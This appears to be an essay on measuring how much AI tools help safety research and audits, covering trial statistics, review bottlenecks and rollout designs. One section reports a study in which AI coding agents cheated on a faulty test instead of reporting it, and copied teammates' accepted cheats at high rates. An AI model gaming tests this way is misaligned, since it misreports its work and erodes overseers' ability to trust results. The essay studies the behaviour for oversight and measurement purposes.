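Among the 16 AI trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, the median trial had 110 participants, and three trials were unlikely ever to be published. If a trial of 110 people gives AI to half of them and the success rate is near 50%, only a difference of about 19 percentage points or more will be statistically significant. If AI's true effect is 10 points, every significant result in its favour will therefore show an effect nearly twice that size or larger. Some unfavourable results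 are published, such as METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down. But the nudge units kept a complete record of their trials and nobody does so for AI trials, so the size of the bias from selective publication is unknown.

The largest reported gains in automated alignment research come from Anthropic, whose staff built the agents, chose the problems and closed loopholes as the agents found them. Another organisation might gain less because it knows the model less well and gives up sooner. Nobody has given the same agents to an outside team and compared the results, so this is a guess. The gains elsewhere could even be larger, as Allcott's point about similar programmes suggests. Anthropic's researchers already use AI heavily, and a new agent might add more at a university that has none.

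Outsiders also cannot easily judge how favourable a company's conditions were. *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect* identifies unequal information as a key reason expansions disappoint. The people who ran a pilot know things about it that the people deciding whether to expand it do not.

The evidence on the choice of problems is firmer. Chen and colleagues deliberately had their agents work on failures that had public benchmarks, much as electricity companies started with heavy users. Results have been worse where researchers have looked beyond such problems. One weak-to-strong method that worked on small models gave no clear gain in production training, and AI models were barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals. Gains on the first ten problems are therefore a poor predictor of gains on the next hundred.

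Competition for computing power could also reduce the gains. Al-Ubaydli and List describe an experiment in Seattle in which a $5 coupon led Uber customers to take enough extra rides to pay for the discount. When Uber offered it to many more people, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell overall. Similarly, one safety team's agents might run their experiments on spare processors, but if every team had agents, the experiments would queue. This is also an analogy, but it fits Tadepalli's estimate that faster researchers achieve much less without extra computing power.

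### When output outgrows review

Expert reviewers may be the scarcest input. If a lab's reviewers can check 10 results a week and AI raises its output from 10 to 50, either 40 results have to wait each week or each result gets a fifth of the attention. If they wait, the backlog after ten weeks is 400 results, which would take the reviewers 40 weeks to clear even if no more arrived.

To compare the two options, we assume that one result in five is wrong, that a full review catches 80% of the wrong results and a review a fifth as long catches 30%, and that reviewers never reject a sound result.

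| Each week | Before AI | With AI, extra results wait | With AI, attention is spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results produced | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Results reviewed | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound results accepted | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong results accepted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 4.8% | 4.8% | 14.9% |

If the extra results wait for review, the lab produces five times as many results with AI but checks no more than before. If the reviewers instead spread their attention across all the results, the lab accepts five times as many sound results and more than 17 times as many wrong ones. That is 32 extra sound results for 6.6 extra wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong result does less harm than about five sound ones do good. This might be true of small improvements to a training method, but probably not of claims that a model is safe to release.

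The lab could do better by reviewing only the ten most promising results, if someone could identify them in advance. It could use AI reviewers, but they may share the blind spots of the AI that did the research. Or it could hire four new reviewers for every one it has, and face California's problem of inexperienced hires. These reviewers would improve with experience, as the teachers did, but AI might have raised the lab's output again by then.

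The figures in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how review quality changes as AI produces more research. The best evidence that the problem is real comes from METR's Hugging Face investigation, in which METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it considered unreliable.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some problems arise only when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the predictions and analysis were fixed in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to stop and report the problem if they could not do the task as specified.

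When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, which could exaggerate that contrast, so Vaid also controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. The main model probably started so far above 7% because these agents had also read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without seeing anyone else do it.

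An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code showed them how to pass. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

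A developer that tested agents one at a time would expect about 7% of them to cheat. But in a team of 16 such agents, the chance that at least one cheats is 69%. If an automatic check accepts the cheat and the whole team sees it, Vaid's figures imply that

expected share cheating in the next round ≈ (1 − 0.93¹⁶) × 0.94 ≈ 65%

The one-agent pilot would have measured its 7% correctly and still been wrong about the team by a factor of nine.

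Real safety work has similar channels, since the agents in Anthropic's April study shared their findings on a forum. But the 94% might not carry over. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass honestly. He planted the first cheat in most of his 17 experiments, and 14 of the 17 used only gpt-5.6-luna. Even agents running that model did not always copy a cheating neighbour. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agent cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

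### Studies that end after the model has gone

Kenya's government expanded its programme before it could learn from the pilot, and AI developers often move even faster. Participants in Active Site's biology trial received two new models in the last weeks of the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

This does not necessarily shrink the gains. Opower's letters stayed much the same from one site to the next, while a new AI model is usually more capable than the last, so an old trial may understate what AI can now do. But behaviour can change along with capability. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two studies used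 different tasks, so the newer model may not be more honest. A developer that tested only one version could have badly misjudged how a team made up of the other would behave.

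## How to design a rollout whose effect can be measured

An organisation can measure a new tool's effect most easily before everyone has it. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called staggered launches an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new technology to everyone at once anyway.

Imagine a government institute with 12 teams that audit AI models. It wants to give every team an AI auditor, an agent that questions a model and drafts findings, but it can train only three teams a quarter to use it. The teams now use ordinary chatbots and catch about 60% of planted flaws.

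### Decisions to make before launch

The institute should first choose one main outcome. A sensible choice is the share of serious planted flaws that a team finds and correctly describes within a fixed number of hours. The institute also has to count false findings on models without planted flaws.

The flaws must be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that people without AI could mostly complete their task, which makes any benefit from AI difficult to see. They also recommend dividing a task into segments, so that people can attempt each segment even if they failed the one before. For example, an audit team that misses a suspicious behaviour could still receive a description of it and try to find the cause.

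The institute should compare the AI auditor with the chatbots its teams already use, and record which versions they use. If it also wants to teach auditing skills, it should teach them to every team at the start. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of the lessons for the effect of the auditor.

Next, the institute should decide how it will respond to each possible result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that automate AI research, including how often defects escape review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that such metrics lack a threshold for when the risk is too high. The institute could commit in advance to withdrawing the AI auditor if it lowers the catch rate, however much time it saves.

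A rollout needs a rule for stopping early. If analysts test the result after each of five equal batches of data and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, a useless tool has about a 14% chance of producing a "significant" result. Medical trials commonly limit this risk by stopping early only for overwhelming evidence, such as a p-value below 0.001, and otherwise continuing to the planned end.

The institute should preregister all these decisions. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends reporting every later departure from the plan. The details of the planted flaws have to stay secret, but the institute can publish a cryptographic hash of the document that describes them, which is a short code computed from its contents. Anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

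### How many planted flaws the institute needs

For two equal groups of independent flaws, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The last column of the table applies if each team handles ten flaws and results within a team have a correlation of 0.1.

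| Catch rate rises from 60% to | Flaws per group, if independent | Flaws per group, ten per team |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,470 | 2,790 |
| 70% | 350 | 670 |
| 75% | 150 | 280 |
| 80% | 80 | 150 |
| 94% | 20 | 38 |

With only 20 flaws in each group, the institute could reliably detect only a rise to 94% or higher. Romero-Severson and colleagues had even less data. Three of the five participants with AI finished the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should aim for rich description instead of statistical power. Such description is reasonable for learning where people get stuck, but an institute can't use it to determine whether its catch rate has gone up.

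The last column is higher because some teams are better than others, so ten results from one team contain less information than ten results from ten teams. The required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (flaws per team − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

At ten flaws per team, 670 flaws would require 67 teams in each group, and the institute has 12 in total. Planting more flaws per team would not make up for the shortage of teams. With a within-team correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of flaws from one team provides only as much information as ten independent flaws, so six teams provide at most as much as 60. If the institute gave the AI auditor to six teams and compared them with the other six, it could not reliably detect a rise from 60% unless the rise reached about 82%, no matter how many flaws it planted.

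Comparing each team with itself removes the effect of stable differences in skill. If every team audits some flawed models with the AI auditor and some without it, in random order, about 27 flaws per team in each condition are enough to detect a rise to 70%. The institute needs only 54 flawed models, because all 12 teams can audit the same ones, with six teams using the AI on each model and six working without it. Each flaw then appears equally often in both conditions, so differences in difficulty also cancel out. However, this design requires that teams not discuss the models with each other, and the 54 flaws may not be representative of other flaws.

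Showing that a tool does no harm can take more data than showing that it helps. If the institute mainly wants to save time, it might accept the AI auditor as long as the catch rate falls by less than five percentage points. Ruling out a larger fall would take about 1,500 independent flaws per group.

### Starting teams in a random order

Teams may refuse to switch the AI auditor on and off, just as METR's programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. A stepped-wedge design avoids this by letting every team keep the tool once they start using it. The institute randomly divides the teams into four groups of three. Nobody has the AI auditor in the first quarter, and one group starts using it in each of the next four quarters.

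*The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) recommends this design when people expect a tool to do more good than harm, or when it can't be given to everyone at once. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* adds that delaying a tool mainly to measure it is ethical only if there is real doubt about whether the tool works. The institute meets this condition more easily because it can train only three teams a quarter, so most teams would have to wait anyway.

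The standard analysis fits the model

catch rate = team's baseline + quarter's effect + δ × (1 with the AI auditor, 0 without)

and reports δ as the uplift. The quarter's effect is essential because more teams have the AI auditor as time passes. If ordinary chatbots also improve during the year, a simple comparison of before and after would credit the AI auditor with their improvement. Researchers sometimes make this mistake: *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found ten completed analyses from 2010 to 2014, one of which did not account for time trends.

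With ten flaws per team per quarter and the same correlation as before, this design could detect a rise of about 18 points. Detecting a ten-point rise would take about 35 flaws per team per quarter, or 2,100 audited flaws over the five quarters. That is more than three times as many as random switching would need, because this design makes it harder to separate the AI auditor's effect from changes over time.

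The model also assumes that the tool has its full effect immediately. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that if it doesn't, the estimate of δ becomes a weighted sum of the effects in the first, second and later quarters of use, and some of the weights can be negative. The table applies their formula to the institute, with ten flaws per team per quarter.

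| Quarter of use | Weight | Gain if teams learn slowly | Gain if novelty wears off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0 points | 15 points |
| Second | 0.30 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third | −0.05 | 10 points | 5 points |
| Fourth | −0.15 | 15 points | 0 points |
| True average | | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Standard estimate | | −1.3 points | 16 points |

A tool that helps more each quarter looks slightly harmful, while one whose benefit disappears looks twice as helpful as it was on average. This happens because the analysis partly uses the early starters as a comparison group for the late ones. If the early starters are still improving when the late starters get the tool, the late starters seem to fall behind.

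Auditors will probably take months to learn how to use an AI auditor, so the institute should estimate the effect separately for each quarter of use and average the results. This average is less precise than the standard model's estimate, which could have the wrong sign. The institute could also leave out the first few weeks of use, when teams are still learning the controls.

### When nobody has to wait

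If every team insists on having the AI auditor at once, the institute can still randomise something that affects how much they use it. In an encouragement design, six randomly chosen teams get a specialist who sets up the AI auditor for them, while the other six have to do it themselves. The estimated effect of use is

(catch rate with encouragement − catch rate without it) / (share of audits using AI with encouragement − share without it)

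This is the same correction that turns an effect of permission into an effect of use. If the specialist raises use from 50% to 70% of audits, and using the AI auditor raises a team's catch rate by ten percentage points, the encouraged teams' catch rate rises by only two points. Detecting that rise would take about 8,800 independent flaws per group, 25 times as many as detecting a ten-point rise. Twelve teams could not provide that much information, so the institute would have to randomise encouragement for each audit.

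The estimate also assumes that encouragement affects the catch rate only through use of the AI. If the specialist's advice directly raises the catch rate by one percentage point, dividing by 0.2 overstates the AI's benefit by five points. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate applies only to audits where encouragement changed whether the team used the AI, not to teams that would always or never use it.

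Sometimes management insists on choosing who starts. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, one of the fallbacks that *Principles and Guidelines* suggests when randomisation isn't feasible:

effect = (change in adopters' catch rate) − (change in other teams' catch rate)

If the adopters improve from 60% to 72% and the others from 58% to 63%, the estimated effect of the AI auditor is 12 − 5 = 7 points. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the auditor. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate will be wrong if one was already improving faster.

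Management could easily violate this assumption by helping struggling teams first. A team that catches 60% of flaws in the long run will, by bad luck, catch four or fewer out of ten in about one quarter in six. Teams chosen after such a quarter will tend to improve whether or not they get the AI auditor. Comparing trends over several earlier quarters can expose some problems, but a small institute won't have enough data to see most of them. With six teams in each group and ten flaws per team per quarter, the estimate of seven points has a margin of error of about 24 points. Drawing the starting order by lot is free and works much better.

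### Randomising between versions

Once all the teams rely on an AI auditor, the practical question is usually whether to replace it with a newer version. The institute can randomly assign one of the two versions to each audit, as METR's pilot did with participants, without asking anyone to work unaided. The estimator is

effect = average over teams of (catch rate with new version − catch rate with old version)

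The arithmetic is the same as for random switching, so 27 flaws per team with each version would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 70%. New versions may bring smaller gains, and detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 independent flaws per group.

Like METR's pilot, this design can't show how much either version helps compared with the older tools. If both versions led auditors to miss the same kind of flaw, the measured difference would be zero. Teams may also learn a technique from the newer version and use it with the older version, which would make the two look more alike. The institute can reduce these problems by assigning a few audits to the older tools and by letting teams practise with both versions first.

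### Grading without knowing who used AI

Graders must decide whether each team's report correctly describes the planted flaw. If they know which teams used AI, their opinion of AI may affect the marks they give. Suppose assisted teams catch 60% of the flaws, but their reports sound so authoritative that graders also credit them with one in ten of the flaws they missed. The measured catch rate would then be 64%.

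*Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying information from the reports, shuffling them, and using graders who have no other role in the study. AI-written reports often have a recognisable style, so teams should enter each finding in a fixed form with fields for the behaviour, evidence and severity. Teams can check the blinding by asking graders to guess which reports involved AI. If the graders do better than chance, the blinding has failed at least partly. Two people should grade a sample independently, and the guidelines suggest requiring a reliability score above 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement.

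### Planting flaws in live work

Teams may try harder when they know they are in a study. To measure how they normally work, the institute can hide flawed models among their ordinary assignments. Airport screening software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Chan and colleagues propose a related metric for companies, the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that their usual oversight systems catch. But they would test this in a copy of the working environment to prevent real damage.

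The institute would also need staff to agree in advance to unannounced tests, and a small group outside the audit teams to keep the list of planted flaws. That group must step in before anyone releases a flawed model or spends weeks repairing it, and should tell the audit team soon afterwards.

Secret flaws must also be rare. If they are much more common than real ones, auditors become unusually alert, and the results no longer reflect ordinary work. Keeping them rare makes the method slow. At two secret flaws per team per month, or 24 across the institute, collecting the roughly 640 required to detect a ten-point rise would take more than two years, even with random switching. Secret flaws are therefore more useful for checking whether results from announced tests hold in daily work than for measuring a small uplift.

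### Keeping some work unaided

Auditors who always use AI may become worse at noticing when it is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI while learning a new programming library left developers with a weaker conceptual understanding and made them worse at debugging. Experienced auditors may not lose skill in the same way, since those developers were still learning, but the institute has good reason to check.

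Each team could do one audit in ten without AI, to check whether its unaided performance falls after adoption. The stepped-wedge rollout helps here because teams still waiting for AI show how unaided performance would have changed anyway. With ten flaws per team in unaided audits before adoption and ten after, the institute would reliably notice a fall in the share of flaws found from 60% to about 42%, but not a fall to 50%.

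Bodkin and colleagues propose a complementary check called a comprehension audit. Independent experts choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help and at short notice. If they can't, any release that depends on the work stops until they can. The probability of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is

1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

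If the institute questions each of its 12 teams about one report a quarter, its chance of finding at least one poorly understood report that quarter is 97% if 25% of reports are poorly understood, and 46% if 5% are. These comprehension audits are still a proposal, and a team may be able to explain a report that is wrong. But a team that can't explain its own findings is unlikely to notice when the AI auditor has made a mistake.

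### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

The institute can learn little from planted flaws about whether an audit prevented harm. To find out, it should follow the models it clears, as screening programmes follow women after a clear mammogram. A year later, it could use newer tools to re-examine a random sample of old audits, including audits that found nothing, without telling the reviewers which teams had used the AI auditor.

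Chan and colleagues propose a similar retrospective for AI-generated research, in which companies would record how people reviewed each output, how severe any defects were, and when the defects were discovered. They warn that existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors, which would make AI-assisted work look better than it is. They expect this metric to take the most effort of those they propose for measuring how automation affects oversight.

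If the institute can't wait a year, it can use a surrogate index, a method developed by the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang. It first uses old audits, whose later results it knows, to find how several early measures together predict the late outcome. It then applies the same formula to the new audits:

effect = average predicted outcome with AI − average predicted outcome without AI

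For example, the old audits might show that

later serious faults per 100 cleared models = 20 − 20 × (catch rate) − 5 × (share of findings the developer fixes)

Without the AI auditor, teams catch 60% of planted flaws and developers fix 80% of the teams' findings, so the formula predicts four later faults. With the auditor, teams catch 70%, but developers receive more findings and fix only 60% of them, so the formula predicts three. An institute that used only the catch rate would have predicted two, and so expected twice the benefit.

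Combining early measures makes Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate easier to meet. The condition requires that AI use affect the late outcome only through those measures, so it fails if the AI auditor helps teams find planted flaws but distracts them from natural ones. The relationship between the early measures and the late outcome in the old audits must also hold in the new ones, which is doubtful when the audited models are more capable and better at recognising tests.

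Most institutes will also have too few old audits to estimate such a formula well. If only five serious faults have surfaced after an audit, nobody can tell which early measures predict them. The surrogate index is therefore a longer-term goal for organisations that pool their records. They should keep following the audited models and compare the predictions with what happens.

### Evaluators who can publish bad news

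The institute's managers may have promised that the AI auditor would work, so someone else should hold the list of planted flaws, assign the teams and analyse the results. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, although researchers who depend on a developer may be in a weak position to negotiate such a contract.

AI companies have begun giving outsiders more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees because some serious problems arise long before a model is finished. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR will get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes'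 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. One of them, the research group Transluce, described its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations, with insights for OpenAI and the public. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

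Six weeks may be enough to review existing tests, but not to follow a rollout for five quarters. The institute's contract should cover the whole study and the later re-grading, with payment that doesn't depend on the result. It should set a publication date before anyone sees the data and list the kinds of information the institute may remove. The evaluator should be free to say whether the removed material would change the conclusion, since METR's assessment of Anthropic showed how much readers of a redacted report must take on trust.

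### What survives a new model

A five-quarter study will probably outlast the version of the AI auditor being tested. If a new version is released during the study, the institute can keep using the old one for the study's audits as long as the developer still offers it. Otherwise, it should randomise which teams switch first and treat the new version as a second tool. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) extends the work on changing effects to such cases and finds that, here too, an analysis that assumes constant effects gives an unevenly weighted average.

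| Part of the study | After a model change |
|---|---|
| Measured uplift | Applies only to the old version |
| Planted flaws | Reusable, if they are still hard to find and no AI has trained on them |
| Grading rules, random assignment and analysis code | Reusable |
| Teams' unaided catch rates | Still valid, but need regular updating |
| Surrogate index | Needs checking against new late outcomes |

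Most of the work therefore produces things the institute can reuse. Running the audits mainly takes auditors' time. If each test audit takes a team one day, 54 audits per team use about a fifth of a working year. An institute that only needs to detect a rise from 60% to 75% can run 24 per team, which takes about a tenth of the year. At two a week, those would take three months, so they could finish before many models are replaced.

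After the first rollout, the institute should keep assigning some audits to no AI at all, or to one old version that it can run on its own computers, so that it can measure the total gain directly. It could instead compare each new version with the previous one, as it did in the first rollout, and add up the gains, but the margin of error would grow with each comparison. If each comparison has a margin of seven points, the total over four of them has a margin of 14.
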